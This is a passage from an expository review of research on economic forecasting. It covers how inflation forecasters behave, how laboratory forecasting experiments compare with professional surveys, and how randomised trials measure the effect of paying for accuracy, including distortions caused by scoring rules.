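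Wagner Piazza Gaglianone and colleagues used this contest in 2022 to study attention. The ranking uses the forecasts in the system on a known date, and the researchers found that more forecasters updated their inflation forecasts when that date arrived. Recognition therefore affected behaviour, at least by prompting people to update. It is harder to say how much the ranking improves accuracy, because the forecasters who update for the contest might have updated a few days later without it. The contest also gives feedback within months, which a ranking of ten-year forecasts could not do.

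### Long-range forecasts barely move

Professionals react to economic news, though not all of them revise every forecast in every round. In *Examining the Beliefs of Professional Forecasters*, Jacobs (2026) found that news about unemployment and short-term interest rates influenced short-term forecasts in the US the most. Long-range inflation forecasts move much less, as they did in the 2026 surveys, when forecasts for that year's inflation jumped on both sides of the Atlantic after American and Israeli strikes on Iran raised energy prices.

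| Round in 2026 | US inflation in 2026 | US average, 2026–2035 | Euro-area inflation in 2026 | Euro area, four or five years ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 2.6% | 2.30% | 1.8% | 2.0% |
| Second quarter | 3.5% | 2.40% | 2.7% | 2.0% |
| Third quarter | 3.6% | 2.30% | 2.7% | 2.0% |

The American figures are for consumer prices, and the 2026 figure runs from the last quarter of 2025 to the last quarter of 2026. In the ECB's next round, the forecast for 2026 rose again, to 3.0%, and the long-range forecast stayed at 2.0% (Bentzien, 2026, *EZB*).

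Even the small movement in the American ten-year figure partly reflects expectations for the next few years. In the third quarter the panel expected inflation to average 2.60% over 2026–2030 and 2.30% over the full ten years. These figures imply an average of about 2.0% for 2031–2035, because (10 × 2.30 − 5 × 2.60) ÷ 5 = 2.0. The same calculation for the second quarter gives 2.2%. Both results are approximate, because the five-year and ten-year figures are medians and may come from different people.

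European long-range inflation forecasts cluster even more tightly. In the first quarter of 2024, according to Allayioti and colleagues, 55% of respondents gave exactly 2.0%, the ECB's target, and the middle half of answers lay between 2.0% and 2.1%. The same respondents were much less sure that inflation would be close to 2%. When the ECB combined their probabilities, the middle half of the distribution ran from 1.53% to 2.54%.

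A respondent may write 2.0% because she trusts the central bank to meet its target or has no better information. She may also choose the target because nobody will blame her for it, or because it takes no time. In a special questionnaire in 2023, respondents named the target more often than any other input to their five-year forecasts. They also named other surveys' forecasts more often than before, so some of the agreement may come from copying. Most said that a ten-year horizon would hardly change their answer.

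The clustering can also weaken. When euro-area inflation was low, between 2019 and 2021, the most common long-range forecast fell to 1.6–1.7%, and fewer than 10% of respondents gave 2.0%. *New Evidence on the Anchoring of Inflation Expectations in the Euro Area* (2020) also found that individual forecasters' expectations responded to short-term developments. The panel changed its long-range growth forecasts more, repeatedly lowering them from 2.7% in 2001 to about 1.3% in 2024.

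### What the inflation of 2021–2022 did to the record

Until 2020, the ECB panel's inflation forecasts were usually off by less than a percentage point. Allayioti and colleagues report the average size of the error in percentage points.

| Period | One year ahead | Two years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1999–2008 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 2009–2019 | 0.69 | 0.89 |
| 2020–2023 | 3.44 | 5.19 |

In the last period, the panel's average two-year inflation forecasts were all too low. They averaged 1.45%, while inflation averaged 6.65%.

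The accuracy of the five-year forecasts depended on the year they were for. In late 2017 the panel's average forecast for 2022 was between 1.8% and 2.0%, and actual inflation was 8.4%. EACCNY's *Results of the ECB Survey of Professional Forecasters* (2020) records that in late 2020 the panel expected 1.3% for 2022 and 1.7% for 2025. The first of these forecasts missed by about 7 points and the second by only 0.4, as the ECB (2026) put inflation in 2025 at 2.1%. The 2025 forecast was closer because inflation had come back down by then, not because the panel had more foresight, and an automatic guess of 2.0% would have been closer still.

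Ten-year averages obscure such episodes even more. If a forecaster predicts that inflation will average 2.3% over ten years, and it is 2.3% in nine of them and 7% in the other, the actual average is about 2.8%. Her error is only about half a point, even though she did not foresee the 7% year.

American forecasters were slow to see how long high inflation would last. MNI's *Forecasters Increase Inflation Views* (2022) reports that in early 2022 they raised their forecast for that quarter's consumer price inflation from 3.0% to 5.5%, but expected it to fall to 3.8% by the end of the year. Inflation was still about 7% in the last quarter. Their ten-year forecast for the Federal Reserve's preferred measure of inflation fell slightly, to 2.2%, a few months before that measure peaked at 7.2%. The next few years suggest they were right that the surge would pass, but they badly underestimated its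 size.

A lack of accuracy pay probably doesn't explain the failure. Central bank staff in the euro area, who have their own models and work full-time on the question, made errors of similar size. This makes laziness among survey respondents an unlikely cause. But the comparison doesn't show whether accuracy pay would have reduced the errors, because the central bank staff don't receive it either, as far as anyone has reported.

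*Who Saw It Coming?*, a 2026 paper, attributes the American failure to the experience that forecasters drew on. Their models were estimated mostly on the decades of stable inflation that began in the 1980s, so they gave too little weight to supply shocks. Re-estimating the models with more emphasis on the 1970s closed much of the gap. Household data are consistent with this explanation, since respondents over 60, who had lived through the 1970s, reported higher expected inflation from early 2021. But the re-estimation relied on hindsight, because nobody could be sure in 2021 that the 1970s were the right decade to emphasise. Accuracy pay might have encouraged a few people to look further back, but they could also have put the extra effort into studying the wrong decades.

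Better incentives might improve the surveys' probabilities more than their point forecasts. Allayioti and colleagues note that outcomes fall too often in the tails of respondents' distributions, so the panel seems overconfident. Respondents base these distributions mostly on judgement, even where a model produces their point forecast, and clients who buy a single figure have little reason to check the distribution behind it. The probabilities still contain information that the point forecasts lack. Volz and Wicknig (2025), in *Anchoring of Survey-Based Inflation Expectations*, used them to measure the risk that inflation would settle away from the ECB's target. They found that this risk rose during the inflation surge and later eased, although some concern remained that inflation would stay too high.

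## Laboratory and survey forecasts of inflation compared

Students in learning-to-forecast experiments earn more when they forecast well, while professional forecasters are not paid for answering central bank surveys. Comparing the two groups' errors is an obvious way to look for an effect of paying for accuracy. Cornand and Hubert (2020), in *On the external validity of experimental inflation forecasts*, made such a comparison to find out whether central banks can rely on laboratory forecasts when testing policies. They therefore included many kinds of forecaster and did not try to isolate the effect of pay.

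### Five experiments and five groups outside the laboratory

The laboratory data consist of more than 38,000 forecasts from five experiments at universities in Spain, the Netherlands, France, Italy and Germany. In four of them, students in groups of six or nine forecast the next period's inflation in each of 50 to 70 periods. A computer fed their average forecast into a standard model of the economy, in which a simulated central bank steered inflation towards a target of 3%, 3.5% or 5%. The fifth experiment, by Klaus Adam, was harder because participants knew nothing about how the economy worked and had to set prices as well as forecast inflation.

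Cornand and Hubert compare these students with five groups in the United States. The first is the households that answer the Michigan survey, about 500 each month. The second is the economists who answer the Livingston Survey twice a year, about 50 people whom Cornand and Hubert classify as industry forecasters. The third is the Philadelphia Fed's panel of professional forecasters. The fourth is traders in inflation swaps, contracts in which one side pays a fixed rate and the other pays the actual inflation rate, so the fixed rate roughly reflects what traders expect. The fifth is the Federal Reserve, whose policymakers and staff forecast separately. Most of the data cover 1987–2017, but the swap data begin in 2004 and the staff forecasts end in 2012.

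The table shows one or two typical series for each group. The average error is inflation minus the forecast, in percentage points, so a negative figure means the forecasts were too high. "ns" marks figures not statistically distinguishable from zero.

| Forecasters and horizon | Average error | Size of error ÷ volatility | Carry-over of errors | Weight on past inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory participants, next period | −0.01 (ns) | 0.29 | 0.54 | 0.96 |
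| Households, 1 year | −0.41 | 0.31 | 0.90 | 0.25 |
| Industry economists, 1 year | −0.06 (ns) | 0.38 | −0.10 (ns) | 0.18 |
| Professional forecasters, 1 year | −0.22 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.47 |
| Swap traders, 3 years | −0.74 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.19 |
| Swap traders, 10 years | −1.92 | 1.32 | 0.93 | 0.08 |
| Fed policymakers, next calendar year | −0.05 (ns) | 0.38 | 0.82 | 0.54 |
| Fed staff, 1 year | 0.26 (ns) | 0.42 | 0.24 | 0.23 |

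#### Bias

Cornand and Hubert conclude that laboratory participants overestimated inflation on average, as did households, traders and most series of professional forecasts. But the average error in the laboratory was less than a hundredth of a percentage point, and it is statistically significant only if every forecast is treated as independent, not if similarities between the same person's errors are taken into account. The average also combines errors in opposite directions. Participants in one experiment in Lyon forecast 0.12 points too high, and those in Amsterdam forecast 0.06 points too low.

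Only one of the Fed's eight forecast series was biased, so its forecasts look better on this test, but the ranking depends on the years chosen. In data from 1979 onward, policymakers' forecasts for the next year were 0.39 points too high on average. Households' average error, in data from 1978 onward, was close to zero. A group's average error over a few decades partly reflects whether inflation rose or fell unexpectedly in that time.

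#### Size of the errors

Inflation is harder to forecast when it varies more, so Cornand and Hubert divide the average size of each group's errors by the standard deviation of the inflation rate it was forecasting. Laboratory participants missed by 0.46 points on average, and the standard deviation was about 1.6, which gives a ratio of 0.29. The ratio is also 0.29 for professionals forecasting consumer prices a year ahead. Someone who knew the long-run average and always forecast it would score about 0.8 if inflation followed a bell curve.

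This near-identical result is the strongest evidence that paid students err about as much as unpaid professionals, but it depends heavily on the divisor. The published figures imply that Cornand and Hubert divided by 1.6 for all five experiments, although the experiments had different targets and some of the economies were much more stable than others. In the second Lyon experiment, participants' forecasts had a standard deviation of only 0.52. If inflation there varied about as much, the ratio of their errors to its standard deviation was about 0.50 (0.26 ÷ 0.52), not the published 0.16. The same calculation raises the Amsterdam figure from 0.26 to 0.50. Relative to the economies they faced, some students may have forecast considerably worse than the professionals.

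The Fed's errors are not clearly smaller than the professionals'. Its staff scored 0.42 for consumer prices a year ahead and 0.99 for the Fed's preferred price measure, although these forecasts cover different years from the professionals'.

#### Repeated errors

A forecaster who learns from mistakes should not keep repeating them. In the laboratory, someone whose forecast was 1 point too low tended to be about half a point too low in the next period. Professionals tended to be 0.74 points too low, and households 0.90 points.

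The household figure is weaker evidence of poor forecasting than it looks, because the survey asks each month about the next 12 months. Two consecutive forecasts therefore share 11 months, and one unexpected jump in oil prices can make both wrong. Policymakers also forecast the same calendar year several times. Laboratory forecasts overlap much less, so the participants' repeated errors are stronger evidence of poor forecasting, although they had to make each forecast before seeing the current period's inflation. The Fed's advantage here comes from its staff, whose errors carried over weakly or not at all for consumer prices. The policymakers' errors carried over more than the students' did.

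#### Changes in the forecast

Cornand and Hubert also asked whether the latest change in a forecast predicted its error. They found almost no such relationship for professionals and the Fed. Laboratory results varied by experiment. When participants in Spain and in Tilburg in the Netherlands raised their forecasts by 1 point, inflation tended to exceed the new forecast by 0.23 points, a sign of underreaction. Inflation fell short by almost 0.4 points in both Lyon experiments. Most participants in Lyon knew the central bank's target, which may explain some of the difference.

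Cornand and Hubert call these changes revisions, but they compare a forecast for one date with the previous forecast for an earlier date. A forecaster might expect inflation of 4% this quarter and 3% next quarter, because the effect of a tax rise will wear off. Her forecast falls by a point from one round to the next, though she has not changed her mind about either quarter. That fall should still not predict her errors, so testing whether changes predict errors remains useful. Cornand and Hubert's other test, of whether one change predicts the next, is little help in judging rationality, because a sensible forecaster's changes can follow a pattern when inflation does.

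#### Reliance on past inflation

When past inflation was 1 percentage point higher, laboratory participants forecast inflation almost a full point higher, and professionals about half a point higher. Cornand and Hubert suggest that past inflation stands out in an experiment because participants are trying to coordinate on a number. They also found that participants used the output gap, a measure of how far the economy is from its normal level, more consistently than forecasters outside the laboratory did. This may be because students assume they are meant to use any figure the researcher puts on the screen.

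Traders' expectations depended less on recent inflation at longer horizons, with a weight of 0.19 at three years and 0.08 at ten. Their long-range expectations stayed close to a fixed level, much like those in the professional surveys.

### Why similar errors cannot isolate the effect of pay

Even if the two scores of 0.29 were fully comparable, they would not show that accuracy pay makes no difference. If unpaid students would score 0.36, and either accuracy pay or professional training would lower that to 0.29, then paid students and unpaid professionals would have the same score even though pay and training both helped. Separating the two effects would require scores from unpaid students or from professionals paid for accuracy, and the comparison includes neither.

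Pay and training are also only two of the differences between the groups.

| Difference | Laboratory participants | Professional forecasters | Who probably benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | Accuracy pay | None from the survey, but clients and reputation matter | Unclear |
| Training | Mostly undergraduates in economics, business or engineering | Forecast for a living | Professionals |
| Horizon | One or two periods | One quarter to one year | Laboratory participants |
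| Information | A few series from a simple economy | Many noisy series from a real one | Laboratory participants |
| Influence on the outcome | Their average forecast enters the model directly | Indirect and probably small | Unclear |
| Forecasts compared | Each person's own | The panel's median | Professionals |

As the last row shows, the professionals' score of 0.29 is for the panel's median forecast, while the students' figure comes from individual forecasts. When a panel's members make different mistakes, some of those mistakes cancel out in the median. The newsletter data in the previous section showed that a consensus can beat almost every individual who contributes to it. A typical professional therefore probably scores worse than 0.29.

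Accuracy also means something different in the laboratory, because students' forecasts influence the inflation they are predicting. As in the chicken market described earlier, students can forecast accurately and earn well even when their shared forecasts move the economy away from equilibrium. Professionals forecast an economy that their small panel can barely affect.

The five experiments differed in how strongly they rewarded accuracy, but other differences between them make it hard to isolate the effect of pay. According to Cornand and Hubert, Adam's rewards were relatively weak, and his participants had by far the largest errors, at 1.13 on the normalised scale. His participants also had no description of the economy and had a second task to do, and an earlier study found that combining forecasting with other decisions makes people worse at both. Information can also affect accuracy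 when pay stays the same. In 2014 Luba Petersen found that making participants' past errors more prominent on the screen helped them make smaller ones.

Some evidence indicates that people take unpaid survey questions seriously. Olivier Armantier and colleagues (2015) asked consumers for their inflation expectations, then had the same people make investment choices for real money. Their choices were closely related to their stated expectations. This suggests that the survey answers were sincere, though it can't show whether a reward would have led people to think harder.

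#### What the swap market adds about longer horizons

Swap traders had the most direct financial stake of any group and the largest normalised errors outside Adam's experiment. But they were forecasting much further ahead than anyone else, and swap rates measure beliefs imperfectly, so these errors don't show that money made them careless. A buyer who fears inflation may accept a fixed rate above her own forecast to protect herself, so the rate can overstate the inflation she expects.

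The ten-year swaps are also less informative than their daily prices suggest. The comparison uses only 32 monthly observations, from late 2004 to mid-2007, which concern inflation between late 2014 and mid-2017. The average size of the errors equals the average overestimate, 1.92 points, so all 32 rates were too high. Because they all concern one short period of low inflation, these errors are effectively a single mistake.

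Apart from the swaps, no forecast in Cornand and Hubert's comparison extends beyond the end of the next calendar year. The comparison therefore provides no evidence on forecasts over several decades, and too little on ten-year forecasts to show whether a financial stake improves them.

### Who changes their forecasts, and who disagrees

In a later working paper, *Information Frictions Across Various Types of Inflation Expectations* (2022), Cornand and Hubert examined forecasters' behaviour instead of their accuracy. They dropped Adam's experiment, which had recorded only group averages, and added Petersen's. They then measured how often people changed their forecasts from one round to the next and how widely forecasts varied within each group.

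| Group | Share who changed their forecast | Average change (points) | Range of the middle half of forecasts (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fed policymakers | 94% | 0.39 | 1.05 |
| Laboratory participants | 91% | 1.06 | 0.70 |
| Industry economists | 90% | 1.45 | 2.94 |
| Professional forecasters | 88% | 0.52 | 1.30 |
| Households | 75% | 4.58 | 4.00 |

The students changed their forecasts about as often as professionals did, but by twice as much. They disagreed with one another even less than policymakers did. The earlier paper had concluded that there was no reason to treat laboratory forecasts differently from other forecasts, but this one questions whether they are a good guide to forecasts outside the laboratory, because the students did not consistently resemble any one group. The students were least like households and firms, whose expectations many of these experiments are meant to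 represent.

Some of these figures depend on how each survey works. The Michigan survey accepts only whole numbers, so a household that moves from 2.6% to 2.9% appears not to have changed its forecast. When Cornand and Hubert rounded the professionals' forecasts in the same way, the share who changed them dropped from 88% to 29%. Households also answer six months apart, while professionals answer three months apart. When both groups are compared over three months, the estimated share of households that change their forecasts falls to 50%, while the share of professionals stays at 88%.

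The paper suggests that the students resemble professionals and policymakers because they have a strong incentive to be accurate, see the important information clearly, and forecast in an economy built on a model that central banks themselves use. All three explanations are plausible, but the data can't distinguish between them. Paying for accuracy may also encourage agreement in these experimental economies, since participants earn more by matching one another's expectations. Members of a professional panel who were paid for accuracy would not have the same reason to agree.

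### How forecasters react to news about the future

Another limitation of the experiments that Cornand and Hubert used is that, in most of them, participants forecast each period's inflation only once, so there are no true revisions to study. Lustenhouwer and Salle designed an experiment that produces revisions (*Forecast revisions in the presence of news*, 2022). They recruited 160 students in Amsterdam and Bamberg, divided them into 16 groups of ten, and had them forecast an economy's output for 80 periods. Half of the groups forecast two periods ahead and half forecast six. In the six-period groups, participants could change their forecast for a given period five times before it arrived.

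The news was about government spending, which rose or fell for a single period on seven occasions. Participants learned of each change two or six periods in advance, depending on their group, and knew that the government always kept to its announced plans. They did not know how much the change would affect output. If everyone had forecast perfectly, an extra 20 points of spending would have raised output by about 4.9 points. In each period, the computer randomly selected one of a participant's forecasts of that period's output and paid her according to its accuracy. Participants earned an average of 19 euros for a session of under two hours.

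Surveys had already shown that individual professionals tend to overreact to news, but Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko found in 2015 that average forecasts react too little. Lustenhouwer and Salle found both patterns in the laboratory. When a group raised its average forecast for the next period by 1 point, output tended to exceed that forecast by 0.13 points. When an individual raised her own forecast by 1 point, output tended to fall 0.14 points short of it.

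Individual forecasters can overreact to news while their average forecast underreacts, if they differ in what they notice. Suppose a piece of news should raise everyone's forecast by 1 point. Half of the group notice it and raise their forecasts by 1.2 points, and the other half do nothing. The average rises by only 0.6 points.

This result is more informative about pay than the comparison of average errors. With survey data, it is hard to rule out that forecasters overreact to look bold, or that they lack information others have. Lustenhouwer and Salle's participants had no reputation to protect, all saw the same announcements, and earned more only by being more accurate. Individual overreaction therefore doesn't require a reputational motive, and modest pay for accuracy doesn't eliminate it. Hassan Afrouzi and colleagues have catalogued experiments in which forecasts don't influence the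 outcome, and people in these experiments also depart from rational forecasting, often by extrapolating from the past.

Both reactions were weaker in the laboratory than in surveys. Paying for accuracy could be part of the reason, but Lustenhouwer and Salle emphasise differences in attention. Their participants did almost nothing but forecast the same variable for an hour or two. They improved with practice, and their earnings rose from about 68% of the maximum to about 80% by the end. Survey respondents make one forecast every few months, among many other tasks.

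#### Two periods ahead or six

Individuals in the six-period groups overreacted less than those in the two-period groups. When they raised a forecast, output tended to fall short of the forecast by 0.08 points for every point of the increase, compared with 0.19 in the two-period groups. Output also stayed much closer to the path that perfect forecasting would have produced. But the longer horizon may not have caused these differences, because the six-period groups also had steadier economies to forecast. If everyone raised all their forecasts by 1 point, output rose by only 0.44 points in the six-period economies, compared with 0.84 in the two-period ones. The six-period groups also made three times as many forecasts, and so had more practice. They earned about the same share of the maximum, 74% compared with 72%, perhaps because the steadier economy made up for the harder task.

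After allowing for differences between the groups, Lustenhouwer and Salle found the familiar pattern that errors were larger for more distant periods. Some participants also seem to have ignored distant news at first. When a spending change first appeared, six periods ahead, 16% of the forecasts for that period were exactly zero, meaning no effect on output, compared with 6% one period later. The slider for the most distant forecast started at zero, so some of these participants may have left it there. Each forecast had only a one-in-six chance of counting for pay, which gave participants little reason to respond quickly.

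## Experiments that change only the payment

A randomised trial can show how paying for accuracy affects forecasts. Researchers give everyone the same questions, randomly choose who will earn more for being right, and compare the answers. Comparing the errors of students and professional economists cannot show this, because the two groups differ in too many other ways.

### The same prizes, for accuracy or by lottery

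Karger and colleagues ran such a trial in June 2021 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for money. Participants forecast ten quantities for 30 June, less than four weeks away. These included COVID-19 deaths and vaccinations, the weather, the stock market and oil prices. For each quantity, participants gave the values that they thought the outcome had a 5%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 95% chance of falling below.

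Every participant received $5, and each of three groups had five $100 prizes. In one group, the prizes went to the most accurate forecasters. In another, they went to the people whose forecasts came closest to those of a panel of superforecasters, a form of reciprocal scoring. The researchers told the third group that nobody would score their forecasts, and drew the winners by lottery. With about 430 people in each group, the prizes averaged about $1.17 per person.

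The researchers measured accuracy by squaring the gap between each participant's middle forecast and the outcome, then rescaling the results so that the lottery group had an average error of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Lower scores are better, and most people score below zero because a few very bad forecasts raise the average. The table gives the median for each group, including 17 superforecasters who answered the same questions for $25 and a chance of an accuracy prize.

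| Group | People | Error, middle forecasts | Error, all five forecasts | Minutes spent | Sources consulted per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 433 | −0.34 | −0.32 | 37 | 1.00 |
| Prizes for accuracy | 423 | −0.53 | −0.61 | 41 | 1.50 |
| Prizes for matching the panel | 428 | −0.52 | −0.51 | 44 | 1.35 |
| Superforecasters | 17 | −0.87 | −0.82 | 135 | 2.00 |

On the middle forecasts, both prize groups beat the lottery group by more than chance would explain, and the two prize groups' scores did not differ significantly from each other. Accuracy prizes improved scores by 0.19, about a third of the gap between the lottery group and the superforecasters, who spent more than two hours on the survey.

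When the researchers counted all five forecasts, the group that had to match the panel did slightly worse than the group with accuracy prizes. This measure rewards false confidence, so the accuracy group may have gained its lead partly by giving narrower ranges rather than through better judgement. In an example from the paper, someone forecasts New York's temperature as 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees, and it turns out to be 75. Her squared errors add up to 1,125. If she had entered 80 five times, as if she were certain, they would have added up to only 125.

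#### What the prizes changed

There is little evidence that greater effort produced the better forecasts, though it is the most obvious explanation. People in the two prize groups spent four to seven minutes longer on the survey than those in the lottery group, but they also had to read an explanation of the scoring, which may account for some of that time. They consulted barely more sources, averaging 1.77 and 1.74 per question compared with 1.64, so perhaps they thought harder about much the same information.

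The trial also changed more than the payment. People in the lottery group knew that nobody would check their forecasts, and Karger and colleagues describe them as having no accountability for accuracy. With only $1.17 at stake on average, knowing that forecasts would be scored may have mattered as much as the prize. A fourth group that was scored but not paid would have separated the two effects.

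The researchers also dropped 195 of the 1,479 people who finished the survey, because they had failed comprehension or attention checks, taken less than 15 minutes, or given logically impossible answers. If the lottery made people more careless, removing the most careless would hide part of the effect of pay. The three groups ended up almost equal in size, so the distortion is probably small.

Offering five prizes among more than 400 people might also have tempted participants to gamble, as in the contests described earlier. The typical forecast still improved, so any gambling did not outweigh the benefit of the prizes.

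### Larger rewards for harder problems

The prizes on Prolific were small, but Enke, Gneezy and colleagues tested very large rewards in *Cognitive Biases*. Their participants were 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student answered two questions without a bonus, then two questions of a different kind with a bonus. Depending on the session, a correct answer could earn either 130 shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 (about $130). The larger bonus was more than the typical participant's monthly income.

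The students were solving puzzles with known answers, not making forecasts, but two of the mistakes the researchers studied also matter for forecasting. One is ignoring how common something is. In one question, 1% of women screened at age 40 have breast cancer, and a scan gives a positive result for 80% of women with cancer and 9.6% of women without it. Most people guess that a woman with a positive result probably has cancer. The actual probability is about 7.8%, because women without cancer are so much more numerous that they account for most of the positive results.

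The other mistake is anchoring, which means staying too close to a number just seen. The students first generated a number from their phone number and year of birth. They then said whether a quantity, such as the number of minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter, was above or below it, and gave their own estimate. On a scale of 0 to 100, students who had generated 80 gave estimates about 30 points higher than those who had generated 20. This was true with the large bonus, the small one and none.

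In the other tasks, the researchers counted correct answers.

| Task | No bonus | $1.30 bonus | $130 bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic with a tempting wrong answer | 34% | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, given as percentages | 11% | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, given as numbers of people, with a diagram | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Testing a rule about coloured cards | 12% | 19% | 14% |
| Testing a rule about under-age drinking | 53% | 59% | 62% |

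The small bonus had almost no effect on how long students spent on a question, although this comparison is weaker because the questions without a bonus always came first. The large bonus made them spend 39% longer than the small one did. But it clearly improved results only on the arithmetic, where people can catch the mistake by checking their first answer. The experiment was large enough to rule out a gain of more than four percentage points on the base-rate question in percentages, but the true gain on the version with a diagram could be as large as 18 points.

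Enke and colleagues also found that spending an extra minute on a question was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of answering correctly. They conclude that many of these problems require people to look at them in the right way, which they can't do through effort alone.

An average prize of about a dollar helped on Prolific, while a month's income barely helped in Nairobi, probably mainly because the tasks differed. Someone forecasting vaccinations three weeks ahead can improve a careless guess by looking up the current figure and the recent trend. But extra time may not help people who don't know how to combine a base rate with a test result. Experts forecasting several decades ahead have less to look up, and their answers depend more on how they frame the problem, so the Nairobi results may be the better guide to long-range forecasts.

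### Paying people to say what they believe

Pay can also improve answers without making respondents think harder, if they already know more than their answers show. American surveys regularly find that Democrats and Republicans disagree about facts, such as how the economy has done under a particular president. They may hold different beliefs, or they may be answering to show support for their party.

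*Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics* (Bullock, Gerber and colleagues, 2015) tested the second explanation by paying for correct answers. In the first experiment, as described in Marginal Revolution's *Partisan Bias Diminishes When Partisans Pay* (2013), everyone answered the same factual questions about politics. One group also entered a raffle for an Amazon gift card, and each correct answer improved their chances. The gap between the parties' supporters was much smaller in this group.

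Nieman Lab (2013) also noted that, in the same research, the gap shrank even more when people could earn money by answering "don't know". Suppose a correct answer earns $1, and a respondent has no idea which of four options is right. Any guess is worth 25 cents to her on average, so she loses nothing by picking the one that flatters her party. If "don't know" earns 33 cents, picking the flattering answer costs her 8 cents on average. According to Bullock and colleagues, Americans know little about politics but often recognise this. Under proper scoring rules, an unsure forecaster likewise does better on average by giving a vague forecast than by making a confident guess.

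Money may not be necessary to reduce partisan differences in survey answers. *You Cannot be Serious* (Prior, Sood and Khanna, 2015) reports two surveys of nationally representative samples about economic conditions. Payments and on-screen appeals, both intended to make respondents more accurate, each significantly reduced the differences between the parties. An appeal costs nothing and doesn't depend on the answer becoming known, so an organiser could use one for a forecast of any length. Neither money nor an appeal can remove differences that come from following different news, because those respondents are already saying what they believe.

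The consumers in Olivier Armantier's study invested real money much as their unpaid inflation forecasts implied, which suggests that unpaid answers are not generally insincere. This is compatible with the results above if pay mainly changes the answers of people who have another reason to misstate their beliefs. Voters have such a reason because they enjoy defending their party, whereas few consumers gain anything by claiming to expect 5% inflation when they expect 3%. Forecasters with a public position to defend may be more like the voters.

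### When the payment formula distorts the answer

The raffle and the "don't know" payment were easy to understand. Formulas that reward a probability forecast are more complicated, and a forecaster who studies one closely may become less honest. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) found this effect with the binarized scoring rule, which gives forecasters a chance of winning a fixed prize.

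In one experiment, undergraduates in Pittsburgh read the chance that a computer would select a red urn instead of a blue one, for example eight in ten, and then reported the chance that the selected urn was red. The right answer was the number they had just read, so the task required no forecasting skill. Everyone was told that an accurate report would give them the best chance of winning an $8 prize. One group also saw the exact odds of winning for every possible report.

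| Report | Chance of the prize if the urn is red | Chance if the urn is blue | Overall chance when red is 80% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 0% | 80% |
| 90% | 99% | 19% | 83% |
| 80% | 96% | 36% | 84% |
| 70% | 91% | 51% | 83% |
| 60% | 84% | 64% | 80% |
| 50% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

The students saw the middle two columns but not the last one. Lowering a report from 80% to 70% reduces the chance of the prize by 5 percentage points if the urn is red and raises it by 15 if the urn is blue, which looks attractive to anyone who forgets that red is four times as likely. One participant said they had mostly reported 50% because that gave a 75% chance of the prize whichever urn the computer had selected.

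Students who saw the odds gave a false report 41.5% of the time, compared with 21.7% for those who did not. When the true chance was not 50%, the rates were 52.8% and 20.3%, and many of the extra false reports lay between the true figure and 50%. Another group had a calculator that worked out the overall chance of winning. That group's reports no longer leaned towards 50%, but 32.5% were still false. A further group started without the odds and learned them gradually from the results of each round. Its rate of false reports rose from 21.7% in the first two rounds to 34.2% in the last two.

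When the students had to estimate a probability from the colours of balls drawn from the urn, the effects were smaller but in the same direction. A panel with this tendency would overstate the chance of unlikely events and understate the chance of likely ones.

The distortion can also change what a study concludes. Danz and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment on why men enter competitions more often than women do. When they hid the odds, men were more overconfident than women, as in the original, and this helped explain the difference in entry. But the gap in confidence disappeared from the reports when they showed participants the odds.

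Later work supports the finding. Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa (2025) confirmed the pull towards the centre in *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, but they reanalysed the original data rather than testing new people. In *Rethinking Incentive Compatibility*, Sun (2022) studied a different payment method and also found more false reports when participants could see how it worked, because they misunderstood it. Participants spent the same time on the task either way, so lower effort doesn't explain the result. Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson (2024) reviewed such experiments in *Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* and concluded that the incentives in the most popular methods discourage truthful reports.

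These results don't show that unpaid forecasts are more honest, because both of the main groups in Pittsburgh could win the same $8 and only the explanation differed. Danz and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which paying for beliefs worked better than not paying, including one by Simon Gächter and Elke Renner from 2010. An organiser would probably do best to pay forecasters, tell them that honesty gives them the best chance of a reward, and show the formula only to those who ask. In the group that wasn't given the odds, only one student in 60 asked for it. Karger and colleagues took a similar approach on Prolific, using pictures to explain that forecasts closer to the outcome would score better.

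### What is known about experts

The participants in these trials were mostly students, online workers and members of the public. Karger and colleagues included 17 superforecasters but offered all of them accuracy prizes, so their scores can't be used to measure the effect of the prizes.

Before publishing their results, Enke and colleagues also offered $100 to whichever forecaster came closest to predicting them. The forecasters were 45 researchers and 23 Harvard students with training in experimental economics. On average, they expected the small bonus to raise performance by about 25% and the large one to raise it by another 25%. More than half of their predictions fell outside the margin of error around the actual result, and nine in ten of those overestimated the effect of pay. The prize did not prevent a shared mistake in the forecasters' own field, but without an unpaid group for comparison,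 we can't tell whether it reduced the mistake.

Experts may gain less from extra effort than other forecasters do. In *Predicting Experimental Results*, DellaVigna and Pope (2017) asked 208 academics to forecast how hard online workers would work at a dull typing task under 15 different kinds of encouragement. They also asked students and online workers to make these forecasts. Among the online workers, those who took longer were more accurate, but the evidence for this was weaker among the academics. This is only a correlation, and careful people may be both slower and more accurate for other reasons. The forecasts also took just a few minutes, so the result is little evidence of what an expert could achieve with a week of work.

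Asking more experts was a surer way to improve accuracy. The academics' average forecast was more accurate than 96% of the individual academics, and averaging five forecasts was much better than relying on one. An organiser with a fixed budget might therefore improve accuracy more by recruiting extra forecasters for a flat fee than by offering a bonus to a few.

The Social Science Prediction Platform, a website where researchers forecast the results of studies, pays its panellists for both participation and accuracy. According to its *About the Forecasting Panel*, graduate students, faculty and other researchers on the panel receive $200 for each six months in which they complete at least 80% of the surveys, usually out of 15 to 25 projects. Those who stay for a full year and finish in the top half for accuracy receive another $300.

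This bonus is less of a gamble than a single prize, because half of those who qualify will receive it. But panellists who are confident of finishing in the top half, or who have no hope of it, have little reason to improve. Those near the middle have the most to gain from extra work. The platform offers the bonus to the whole panel, so it can't compare panellists who are offered the bonus with those who aren't. Offering it to a randomly chosen half of the panel would make that comparison possible, and many of the studies would produce results soon enough to score the forecasts.

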